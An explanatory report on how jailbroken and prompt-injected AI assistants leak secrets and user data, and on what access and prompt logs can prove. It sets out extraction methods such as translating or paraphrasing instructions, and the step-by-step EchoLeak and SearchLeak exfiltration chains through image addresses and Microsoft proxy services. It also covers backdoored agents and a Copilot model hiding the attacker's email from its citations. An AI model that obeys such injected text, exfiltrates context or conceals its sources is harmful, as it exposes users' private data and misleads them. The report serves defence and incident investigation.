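# Data leaks from jailbroken AI models and the access logs used to investigate them

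## What a context window holds and what an access log records

Companies now give their staff and customers AI assistants that can search the organisation's files, open a user's mail and answer from what they find. These assistants are built on large language models, which are programs that write by predicting text one small piece at a time. An assistant can repeat anything it reads, and people have found many ways to make assistants reveal their company's instructions, a user's correspondence, passwords and earlier conversations to the wrong person. The organisation then has to work out what leaked and how. An obvious place to start is the access log, which should hold one record for each time a person or program read an item.

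Suppose an employee asks such an assistant what the company plans for next year. The assistant searches the files, reads a confidential memo about closing a factory, and writes an answer. Two weeks later, a paragraph of the memo appears word for word on a public website. The access log records that the assistant opened the memo in that employee's session. This establishes only that the memo's text could have leaked through the assistant, and other evidence is needed to show that it did.

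### What the model has in front of it

The context window is all the text a model can read while it produces an answer. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) given to the model. The user's question is often a small part of it. The operator, meaning the company that runs the assistant, supplies a system prompt, which describes the assistant's role and rules, and usually descriptions of the tools it may use. The context also includes the conversation so far. If the assistant uses retrieval, the system searches for documents that look relevant and adds parts of them. Agents, which are models that act through tools over several steps, add the result of each tool call, and some read back notes they saved in earlier sessions.

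An agent chooses much of what enters its context window while it works. Anthropic describes agents that keep a file path or link and load the contents when the task seems to need them, so nobody can list in advance what a given session will contain. When a conversation nears the window's limit, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has the model summarise it, then continues in a new window with the summary and the five most recently accessed files. Some systems also use helper agents, each with its own window, that return summaries of often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

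These are all sensible engineering, and they all move content without reading the original again. If the assistant in the example saved a note about the factory closure, a session the following week could contain the substance of the memo without the assistant reopening it. A log of file reads would record only the first session.

The model receives all of this as one sequence, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as a continuous stream of tokens, with tags marking the operator's instructions, the user's words and the output of tools. The tags also indicate rank. The operator's text outranks the user's, and the model should use a tool's output without following instructions in it. The model has learned to respect the tags, more or less, but the software does not enforce them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December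 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

### Who compromised the model

A jailbreak is input, normally from the user, that makes a model break the rules its developer or operator set. In the memo case, the employee may have had permission to ask the assistant about company plans in general terms, and may have persuaded it to recite the paragraph that its instructions told it to withhold. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this under "direct prompting attacks". One aim it lists for such attacks is to extract private information that the operator put in the context but did not mean the user to see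 unfiltered.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, placing malicious instructions in the conversation. The field mostly uses the term this way, but NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection by the user. Microsoft calls that user prompt injection and the third-party kind cross-prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive inside a document, an email, a web page or the description of a tool. David C gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate who has never logged in to the recruiter's system hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

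For the memo, an indirect injection would mean that the employee's mailbox contained an outsider's email and that the assistant read the email and the memo in the same session. The employee would have done nothing wrong, and NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed in such attacks. But the access record for the memo would carry the employee's name, because the assistant was working in the employee's session and under the employee's permissions. Microsoft judges that indirect attacks are riskier than jailbreaks, though less well known, because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. A user's jailbreak starts with someone to whom the organisation has already given access.

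The fault can also lie in the model itself. Anyone who controls part of the training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained backdoored agents to fetch stored information about a user and send it out through what looked like ordinary searches. NIST notes that companies commonly build on third-party models, and that researchers have shown backdoors surviving both a customer's later fine-tuning and additional safety training. An investigator who searches the prompts for a malicious instruction might not find one, since the turn that set off the leak may contain only an innocent question.

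Press reports may use "jailbreak" to mean any of these. Specialists are not much more consistent. NIST defines a jailbreak as something the user does, but also uses the word for a technique inside indirect injections and for the effect of a backdoor planted through poisoned training data. Conversely, Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that people use it when they mean jailbreaking. He thinks this does practical harm, because developers who think injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing decide that it is the vendor's problem, then connect the chatbot to their customers' data.

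Two other kinds of leak are often mentioned alongside these. A model can reproduce fragments of its training text, and an attacker with enough queries can learn something about a model's internal parameters (its weights) or steal them outright. NIST treats both as distinct from the theft of prompts and context. They also pose a different problem for logging. If the factory memo had been in the training data, it would have been read during training, perhaps months earlier, and no record of the employee's session would show that. The rest of this report covers text that a system gave a model while it was in use.

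### Disclosure and escape

Making a model disclose a secret and getting that secret to the attacker are separate steps. The difference matters little when the attacker is the user, because the model's answer appears on the attacker's own screen. An outsider who has planted instructions in an email needs the model to put the memo's text somewhere it should not go. The outsider also needs an exfiltration channel, a route by which that text leaves, such as a tool call or an image that the user's software loads automatically.

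The same distinction applies to Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The first two make a harmful disclosure possible, and the third lets the data out. These steps can happen in different software, as in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025. In the reconstruction in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot only wrote an answer. The user's own software then made the request that would have carried the data away when it displayed that answer.

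Only the second step, moving the data out, has a dependable defence. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and Microsoft's guidance tells designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. A system can, however, refuse to load images from unknown addresses, no matter how persuasive the injected text is. Microsoft (2025) accordingly lists measures that prevent or detect injections separately from those that limit their impact, such as deterministic blocking of known ways to move data out. Vendors seem to have reached the same view. Willison lists fourteen reports of this kind of attack against commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, plus three more from the weeks before he wrote, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

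Blocking the routes by which data can leave works best for a vendor who controls the whole product. Someone who connects an assistant to a dozen tools from different makers may not know how many routes there are. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a route, and even a link for the user to click.

### Four kinds of record

Advice on logging for AI systems tends to be general. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists audit logs that support incident investigation among the practices that companies deploying agents can adopt "where appropriate". David C goes further, suggesting that companies keep enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other systems. Investigators can use these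 records to answer different questions.

| Record | What it holds | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Who or what read which item, when, in which session and under whose authority | Whether the session was exposed to the item | Whether the model repeated any of it |
| Prompt and response | The text the model received and the text it produced | Whether the model disclosed the item in its answer, and often what induced it to | Whether the answer reached an outsider |
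| Tool call | The tool, the arguments the model passed to it and the result | Whether the model handed the item to a tool | What the tool did with it afterwards |
| Outbound request | The destination and, where kept, the content | Whether data left, and for where | Which item the data came from, if the log keeps no content |

Investigators can use the access record to determine whether there was anything to disclose, but not whether disclosure or escape occurred. Prompt-and-response records can show disclosure, provided that they include the model's full input. A log of only what the user typed and what appeared on the screen would omit the retrieved email containing the attacker's instructions, which is the most important evidence in an indirect injection.

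Tool-call records can help show both whether a model disclosed data and whether the data left the system, because passing text to a tool can do both at once. *ContextLeak* (2026), a study of malicious tools that users install by mistake, gives three conditions for a leak: the agent must choose the tool, it must pass the contents of its context to the tool as arguments, and the tool's code must send them to the attacker. A good tool-call record should show the first two, but the agent's operator may not be able to see the third if the tool runs on someone else's server.

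*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database and an audit log that records the call but omits the query and the data that came back. In the paper's terms, the log has covered the action, but nobody can recover what the agent did. The paper also proves that if a machine-checkable rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, no number of logged events can show whether the agent broke the rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is simple, but it means that saying "we log everything" is not enough until someone has checked which fields the logs include.

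### Why exposure is not disclosure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the access log shows twelve sessions in which the assistant opened the memo. The company also kept full prompts and responses. In nine of those sessions, the model read the memo, but nothing from the leaked paragraph appears in its answer or in anything it passed to a tool. In the other three, the model reproduced the paragraph. Two of those answers were shown only to employees cleared to read the memo, as intended. In the third session, the outbound log shows a request to an unfamiliar address a second after the answer appeared.

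That session is now the likely source, and the access log alone could not have distinguished it from the other eleven. But the case depends on the outbound record. If the log kept the destination without the content, the request might have carried the paragraph or might have only loaded an ordinary image. Either of the other two employees, or anyone who opened the memo without the assistant, could also have copied the text from the screen by hand, and none of the four records would show it.

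An access record can also overstate exposure. Retrieval often places only some passages of a document in the context, so an entry that names the whole memo does not show whether the leaked paragraph was among them. If the assistant received only page one and the paragraph is on page six, that retrieval was not the source of the leak. The record can understate exposure when notes or summaries bring the memo's contents into a session that has no entry for the memo.

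An access log narrows the search for the source of a leak. If every access produced a record, a property called completeness, and the log also covers the notes and summaries that pass the memo's content on, then any leak through the assistant must have come from one of the listed sessions, and the investigator can rule out thousands of others. Without completeness, the investigator can't rule out an unlisted session, because the assistant may have read the memo there without leaving a record.

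## Secrets placed in a prompt and why models reveal them

In the simplest kind of leak, the operator writes a secret into the model's system prompt, tells the model not to reveal it, and opens the assistant to the public. A user who wants the secret then gets the model to reveal it.

Microsoft's Bing Chat is the best-known early case. In February 2023 users got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, and news sites published them and explained why it called itself Sydney. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, later extracted a Bing Chat prompt that included an instruction to refuse to discuss its prompts, instructions or rules. Their request failed in English, probably because Microsoft filtered out answers that repeated the prompt word for word, but it worked in Japanese.

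An outsider who extracts a prompt this way usually has no original to compare it with, and language models can make up a plausible one. Claims to have extracted a real prompt were therefore hard to check.

### Two early experiments

To get round this, Zhang and colleagues worked with prompts they already knew. They gave 11 models 853 test prompts from three collections and sent up to 105 differently worded requests to extract each prompt. An extraction counted as a success if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Average success ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95% on Llama-2-chat-70B, with GPT-4 at 86%. When every sentence had to appear word for word, the averages were between 42.5% and 74.1%.

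The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell a real prompt from an invented one without seeing the original. They trained a classifier to compare a model's answers to different requests, reasoning that a model is unlikely to invent the same text repeatedly. When the classifier was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models they reported.

These prompts did not tell the models to keep them secret, so the experiment measured how readily models repeat instructions they have not been told to protect. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, a contest at a machine-learning security conference in which teams had to protect a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. They could add instructions, a program that filtered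 the answers, and a second language model that filtered them again. The organisers checked that the defended models still answered ordinary questions, because a model could otherwise protect the secret by refusing every request. Of the 72 defences, 44 passed this check.

Attackers could practise freely on copies of each defence that held random secrets. In the scored round that followed, they lost points for every additional chat. Each of the 44 defences was broken by at least one team. The organisers recorded 137,063 chats, of which 5,461, or 4%, ended with the correct secret. That 4% averages over strong and weak defences, practice and scored rounds, and very unequal teams. Of the 65 attacking teams in the data, 30 never extracted a secret.

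The best defenders planted decoys, fake secrets for the model to reveal instead of the real one. These worked until attackers noticed that they got the same string whatever they tried, and asked the model to ignore it. Some attackers even used the defence to check their guesses, because a filter that reacted only to the real secret confirmed a correct guess without using up a scored attempt.

The organisers labelled a chat successful when a team linked a correct guess to it. They note that a team could extract the secret one character per chat, in which case only the last chat would be labelled, though this was rare in the contest. The same method would cause problems for an investigator searching a company's prompt-and-response log, because no single answer would contain the secret.

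### Results on current models

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran a similar game against 363 models listed in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a researcher steered it for much of the campaign. The agent obtained the code from 296 models, about 86% of those it could test, and failed against 50. It could not test the other 17, for example because they produced only audio.

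The newest models from the large American developers did much better than that average, as this selection from the results shows.

| Developer | Models that revealed the code | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
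| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |

This is an improvement on 2023, when a fixed list of requests extracted most of GPT-4's prompts. But the improvement has been uneven. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while three of its successors revealed it. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest models with downloadable weights, also revealed it, as did many older models that were still on sale. A company whose assistant runs on one of those older models does not benefit from its vendor's later releases.

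Serpa and colleagues failed to capture the code from 50 models, which they treat only as evidence that their own attempts did not work. They treat a capture as proof that a model once put a user's request above the operator's order. They used one attacking agent, mostly sent single messages, and counted only exact copies of the code, so Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was counted as uncaptured despite a partial leak. The code was also meaningless, and they did not test whether a model might guard something labelled as a customer's password more closely. The earlier *Just Ask* (January 2026) reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models it covered, though closed frontier models took more turns. The two studies differ too much to show a trend, but the earlier result is a reason not to assume that the uncaptured models are safe.

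### Why an order to keep quiet is weak

A secret in a prompt stays in the context window even when the prompt tells the model not to reveal it. Only a tendency to refuse, learned from training examples, keeps the model from including the secret in its answer, and that tendency is strongest for requests that resemble those examples.

Serpa and colleagues' agent made about four in five of its first captures by asking models to translate, paraphrase or reformat their own instructions, which included the secret code, rather than by openly demanding the code. The agent tried several of these methods early, when the easy models had not yet been captured, so the share is weak evidence of which method is best. Developers train models to be good at this kind of editing. To protect the code, a model had to detect that a routine task conflicted with an order it had received, and it often failed to do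 so.

Operators can add a filter that checks answers before the user sees them. Zhang and colleagues tested one that blanked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. With the original requests, the filter cut extraction to zero on all three models they report. The researchers then asked for the prompt in an altered form that they could convert back. Alpaca-7B was too weak to follow such instructions, so the filter still worked. Llama-2-chat-70B followed them well enough for the researchers to extract between 68% and 80% of its prompts, depending on which collection the prompts came from.

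A short fixed string is also the easiest thing to filter, but the factory memo has no such string. An answer that says the company plans to stop production at the site next year reveals the memo's substance while repeating few of its phrases, and a filter broad enough to catch it would also block many legitimate answers.

A model that refuses to reveal a secret can still leak it through its answers to unrelated requests. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight proprietary models a number to protect. None revealed it in 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models unrelated, harmless tasks and trained a separate program, a decoder, to guess the number from the answers. The best decoders recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, where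 a blind guess would be right one time in ten thousand.

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the secret leaks because a model told to protect a value systematically avoids it, which leaves a pattern. A longer confidentiality instruction made the leak worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder recovered 5% of digits with a terse instruction, below the 10% expected by chance, and 64% with a wordy policy.

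This is a laboratory result, and the attacker has to know the number's length and train a decoder on many answers from the same model. For two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder never recovered numbers of four or more digits more often than chance would allow. But the result does limit what investigators can establish from a prompt-and-response log, because they would not find the secret by searching the logged answers for it.

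### Text from the wrong source

Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection succeeds because models judge instructions largely by how the text sounds, when they are supposed to rank them by their tags. They call this error role confusion.

Their evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for each token) and estimate which role the model has assigned to the text. The researchers trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each role's tags in turn, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In an ordinary conversation about gardening, the tags made almost no difference to the scores. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with its original tags, 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words. On four models, text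 written like a user's message but tagged as the output of a tool still scored between 76% and 88% as a user's message.

Role confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In one experiment, the attack text imitated the model's own reasoning. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers rewrote it to keep the argument but remove the model's style. In another, they planted a command in a web page to get an agent to send out a secret file. They made 1,000 attempts, and the success rate ranged from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

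The style experiment is the stronger evidence because the researchers changed one thing, the style, and observed the result, although rewriting a text can change more than its style. The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the largest current models work the same way.

The account also fits a planted command better than a direct request from a user. Most of the requests that worked for Serpa and colleagues did not pretend to come from anyone but the user, and a model could identify the speaker perfectly and still decide that a translation was harmless. However, the probes also registered text less strongly as the operator's the further it was from the start of the context, and adding system tags did not help. An order to keep a secret may therefore lose some of its authority, even against a direct request, if it comes at the end of a long system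 prompt.

### Many attempts

A user who fails can try again, so a leak that is unlikely on any one attempt can become likely over many. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, that is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. An operator who tests the same assistant 30 times has a 74% chance of seeing no leak. Attempts are also cheap. The full attack that Zhang and colleagues describe cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4.

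Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. The SaTML teams worked out how each defence behaved and adjusted to it, so their later attempts had a better chance than their first. But a model that refuses a request will probably refuse a close copy of it, so a hundred near-identical attempts may be no more likely to succeed than a few independent ones. An average success rate can also mislead when assistants differ. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against one assistant in ten, and none succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on each assistant will break only about a tenth of them, where the formula predicts 63%.

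The same arithmetic applies to the 50 models that held out against Serpa and colleagues. Late in the campaign, the agent had about 2,700 more conversations with the remaining models, roughly fifty for each, and captured one model. If 1% of such attempts succeed against a model, all fifty would still fail about 60% of the time, so the result for any single model is weak evidence that it is resistant. As a group, the models look more resistant, because the agent should have captured around twenty if all of them had been that vulnerable.

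Repeated attempts help an investigator because they leave a run of refusals in the prompt-and-response log before the answer that leaked the secret. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that evidence too weak to mean much in one message can build up over a conversation. It also notes that a direct attack may need only one turn and that successive attempts need not resemble each other. An attacker can also rehearse elsewhere, as the SaTML teams did on their practice copies. In the attack by Fairoze and colleagues, the attacker trains the decoder on the public model before choosing a victim, and only the model's provider could observe that training. The victim's own log might then contain just one polite, ordinary-looking session.

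### Lowering the odds, or removing the secret

A developer could fairly reply that the solution is better training. If training cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a leak in a hundred independent attempts falls from 63% to under 10%, and rate limits or account suspensions can limit the number of attempts. The newest models' results in Serpa and colleagues' tests suggest that developers are lowering p, and that may be enough for a secret of modest value.

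Ye and colleagues accept that training on known attacks works "to a point", but they doubt that it generalises. They cite red-teaming studies in which people almost always broke models that had near-perfect benchmark scores. They also think that a model trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will treat the user's legitimate requests the same way. Fairoze and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training and found that versions from the later stages leaked more through harmless answers than the base model did. Training that makes a model better at refusing direct requests may not make the secret harder to infer.

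OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It says passwords, keys and descriptions of user permissions belong in systems that the model does not read. For example, if an assistant has to query a database, the software that runs the query can add the password, so the model never has it and cannot reveal it. OWASP says that training a model not to disclose its prompt can be effective but is not a guarantee.

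The guidance also locates the harm in weak enforcement rather than in disclosure, unlike most press coverage of leaked prompts. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose instructions mention a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Leaking that figure does little harm unless the instruction is the only thing enforcing the limit, and in that case the bank was vulnerable before anyone extracted the prompt. OWASP adds that a patient user can work out many of an assistant's rules from its behaviour without seeing their wording.

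This advice is right for credentials and easy to follow, but it helps less when the secret is the prompt itself. As Zhang and colleagues point out, some products are little more than a well-written prompt on top of someone else's model, and anyone who obtains the prompt can more or less copy the product. An operator also can't keep the factory memo away from an assistant whose job is to answer questions about it. The operator can, however, control which sessions receive the memo by using ordinary software to check the user's permissions before retrieval, so that users with no right to the memo can't extract it from the assistant.

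## EchoLeak and SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Checking permissions before retrieval does not help when the user is allowed to read the factory memo and someone else supplies the instructions. Researchers have demonstrated this twice against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office software. EchoLeak, which the start-up Aim Security disclosed on 11 June 2025, began with an email from an outsider. SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026, began with a link. In both attacks, the victim's browser sent the data out while displaying Copilot's answer.

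### From an email to a web request

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, lists what Copilot could search on a user's behalf: the mailbox, stored files, the organisation's internal sites and Teams chat history. Although only employees could use Copilot, anyone could give it text to read by emailing an employee.

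Microsoft had anticipated injected instructions and ran a classifier, a program trained to recognise them and keep them from the model, but it let the researchers' email through. Ravia argues that such an email is inherently hard to detect because its instructions could just as well be meant for the person receiving it.

The attack ran only when the employee asked Copilot a question and the retrieval system selected the email as relevant. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. In Aim's demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, so an employee asking about parental leave might have set off the attack. At this stage, Copilot lacked a barrier between outside mail and internal documents, and placed both in the same context window.

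The model then followed the email's instructions and wrote private material from its context into a web address in its answer. The attacker did not need to know what the victim's files contained, because the model selected the material. Ravia says anything in the context could leak, including the earlier conversation, the documents Copilot had fetched and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them.

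Unlike a link, an image can send data without a click, because a browser requests images automatically as it displays a page, and the request includes whatever is in the image's address. Microsoft also had a safeguard against this, a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which a web page may load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request was. The browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

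Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, but the email also caused it to omit the email from those citations. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

### Five months to a fix

Aim co-founder Adir Gruss said his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the repair before Aim published. Gruss called the five months this took "on the (very) high side" and attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

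Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. To Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the fix.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none", though this was only three days after disclosure. Microsoft was well placed to know, because the Teams service ran on its servers and it could have searched the service's records for requests that matched the attack. But in its statement to Goldman, Microsoft did not say what it had searched or how far back its records went, so outsiders cannot verify the finding.

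### One click instead of none

SearchLeak put the attacker's instructions in a link, so it did not need an email in the victim's mailbox. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a query as part of its web address, which lets people share a link to a search. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), Copilot treated the text of that query as instructions to follow. An attacker could send the link by any route, and clicking it would start a Copilot session that carried out the instructions. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so software that blocks suspicious addresses was unlikely to block it.

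Copilot searched the victim's mail as instructed and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard converted image markup into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. Browsers display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard acted. The content security policy failed much as before, this time because it allowed requests to Microsoft's Bing search engine, which has a feature that fetches an image from any address a user gives it.

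In its demonstration, Varonis extracted the title of an email. A title can be sensitive because some services put a one-time security code in it, and the code may remain valid for several minutes. Varonis says the attack could also have reached calendar entries, meeting notes and any files that Copilot had indexed for the victim. This is a reasonable inference from how the search worked, although the published example shows only the title.

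Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. As before, Microsoft made the repair on its own servers.

### How severe the two flaws were

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and SearchLeak 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which makes its own assessments, gave both 7.5.

All four numbers come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a score. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 adds a number for impact to a number for ease of exploitation and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. On SearchLeak, Microsoft and the NVD disagreed only about whether the victim had to do something. If the victim doesn't have to act, the sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. Requiring an action lowers the number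 for ease of exploitation from about 3.9 to about 2.8, which makes the sum 6.43 and the score 6.5.

Microsoft's answer fits the published facts better, because Varonis describes an attack that needs a click. The NVD's record gives no reason for its own answer. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported that the two did not disagree and that the NVD also showed 6.5. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of the NVD entry, suggests how The Next Web came to report this. The entry opened on 4 June with Microsoft's assessment, and the NVD added its own four days later, so both now appear.

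The gap between Microsoft's two scores is harder to explain. Besides the click, Microsoft judged that EchoLeak, unlike SearchLeak, could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data. Both attacks ended with a browser sending the victim's data through another Microsoft service, so it is not obvious why Microsoft judged that only EchoLeak reached beyond Copilot. The NVD rated the two flaws identically on every measure. Microsoft also labels SearchLeak "Critical" on a separate severity scale, although its CVSS score of 6.5 counts as medium. The headline scores make SearchLeak look like a much smaller problem, but most of what it could expose was the same.

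### Why permissions did not help

Copilot's access controls worked in both cases. They confirmed that the victim was allowed to read each document Copilot opened, but they did not check whose instructions had led Copilot to open it or where its contents would go next.

Ravia compares this to an old problem in operating systems. Some programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them, so that ordinary users can do a few specific tasks that require those privileges. If a user can make such a program do something else, the user gains access that nobody granted. In EchoLeak, the outsider had no privileges, but Copilot had the victim's. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text made the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

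Willison (2025), in a post about the same research that is also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, doubts that scope violations needed a new name, since he had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products. Ravia in effect replies that precise names lead to precise defences. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which data spills past the memory set aside for it, but naming one variety helped them develop a specific protection against it. Aim was selling protection against scope violations at the time, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the name but not to reject it.

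Tighter permissions would still have reduced the damage. An attacker who takes over an employee's Copilot session can reach the files that employee can open, so someone with access to 200 files exposes far less than someone with access to the whole company's. Many organisations have shared folders more widely than they meant to, and an assistant that searches everything makes those mistakes easier to exploit. But tighter permissions could not have ruled out a leak of the factory memo, because the people planning the closure have to be able to read it, and any of them could have been the victim.

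### What an investigator would find

Neither Aim nor Varonis published records from the victim's side, so the following table is inferred from how the attacks worked. It assumes that the organisation kept all three kinds of record.

| Record | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads of an outsider's email and of internal documents in one session, under the victim's name | Reads of the victim's mail or files, under the victim's name, with no malicious document among them |
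| Prompt and response | An innocent question from the victim, an answer containing an unusual image address, and the attacker's instructions only if the log includes retrieved text | The attacker's instructions, apparently entered by the victim, and an answer containing an unusual image address |
| Outbound request | A request from the victim's browser to a Microsoft Teams address | A request from the victim's browser to a Bing address |

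The access log for EchoLeak would not look suspicious on its own, because employees often ask questions that draw on both a supplier's email and an internal file. A better sign would be the same outside email appearing in sessions about unrelated subjects, since the attacker needs Copilot to retrieve it for as many questions as possible. An investigator could search for that pattern across the whole organisation if Copilot had logged every read, which it has not always done. The sources cited in Copilot's answers could not replace the log, because the attacker's email included an instruction not to cite it.

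SearchLeak could lead an investigator to accuse the wrong person, because the prompt log would appear to show the victim asking Copilot to find private mail and put it in an image address. To clear the victim, the investigator would need evidence from outside Copilot, such as the message that delivered the link and browser history showing that the session opened from a link that already contained the prompt. Varonis advises security teams to monitor for Copilot search links that contain markup or instructions like these.

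In either case, the stored answer would be the most useful single piece of evidence, because the image address in it contains the stolen text and identifies the attacker's server. The log must keep the answer as the model wrote it, because a filter that removes the markup also removes this address.

The outbound log should show whether the browser requested the image address, but the company needs the full address. A log of destinations alone would list only Teams or Bing, which employees' browsers contact all day. The company's network equipment can usually see only the site's name in encrypted traffic, unless the company has set it up to decrypt that traffic. The next request, from Microsoft's service to the attacker, would appear only in Microsoft's records. Even with the attacker's own log, an investigator might not be able to identify the victim. Reddy and Gujral note that the request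 could have come from one of Microsoft's servers instead of the victim's address.

They recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing requests, with protection for users' privacy. These logs would probably be enough to reconstruct either attack if all three share a session identifier. Without one, the investigator would have to match the records by time, which is difficult when hundreds of people are using Copilot at once.

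### Classifiers and filters

EchoLeak shows that a determined team could get past Microsoft's injection classifier. It does not show how many cruder attacks the classifier had stopped, and a classifier that stops most of them is worth having. However, an attacker can keep rewording an email until it gets through, and the classifier has to avoid blocking too many ordinary business messages. Ravia adds that good collections of real injection attempts are scarce, so developers lack the examples they need to train a better classifier.

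Removing links and images does not depend on recognising an attack, but ordinary programming mistakes undid it in these two cases. A filter did not cover every form of link, a safeguard ran too late, and lists of approved addresses included services that could forward requests elsewhere. Microsoft could correct each mistake once it knew about it. The drawback of removal is that users lose outside images and perhaps links they wanted to follow.

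Correcting them one at a time can leave similar weaknesses in place. The list of approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025 had more than two dozen entries, including Bing. Anyone reviewing that list after EchoLeak could have looked for other services that fetch addresses on request, and SearchLeak used one such service a year later. Varonis now recommends this kind of review. It also recommends making markup safe as the browser displays it, because doing so afterwards is too late.

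Varonis found two more one-click leaks in the consumer version of Copilot, *Reprompt* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026). Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026 and CoSnitch in August, eight months after Varonis reported it. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. One company's findings aren't enough to estimate how many such flaws remain, but they suggest that fixing individual leaks has not yet solved the general problem.

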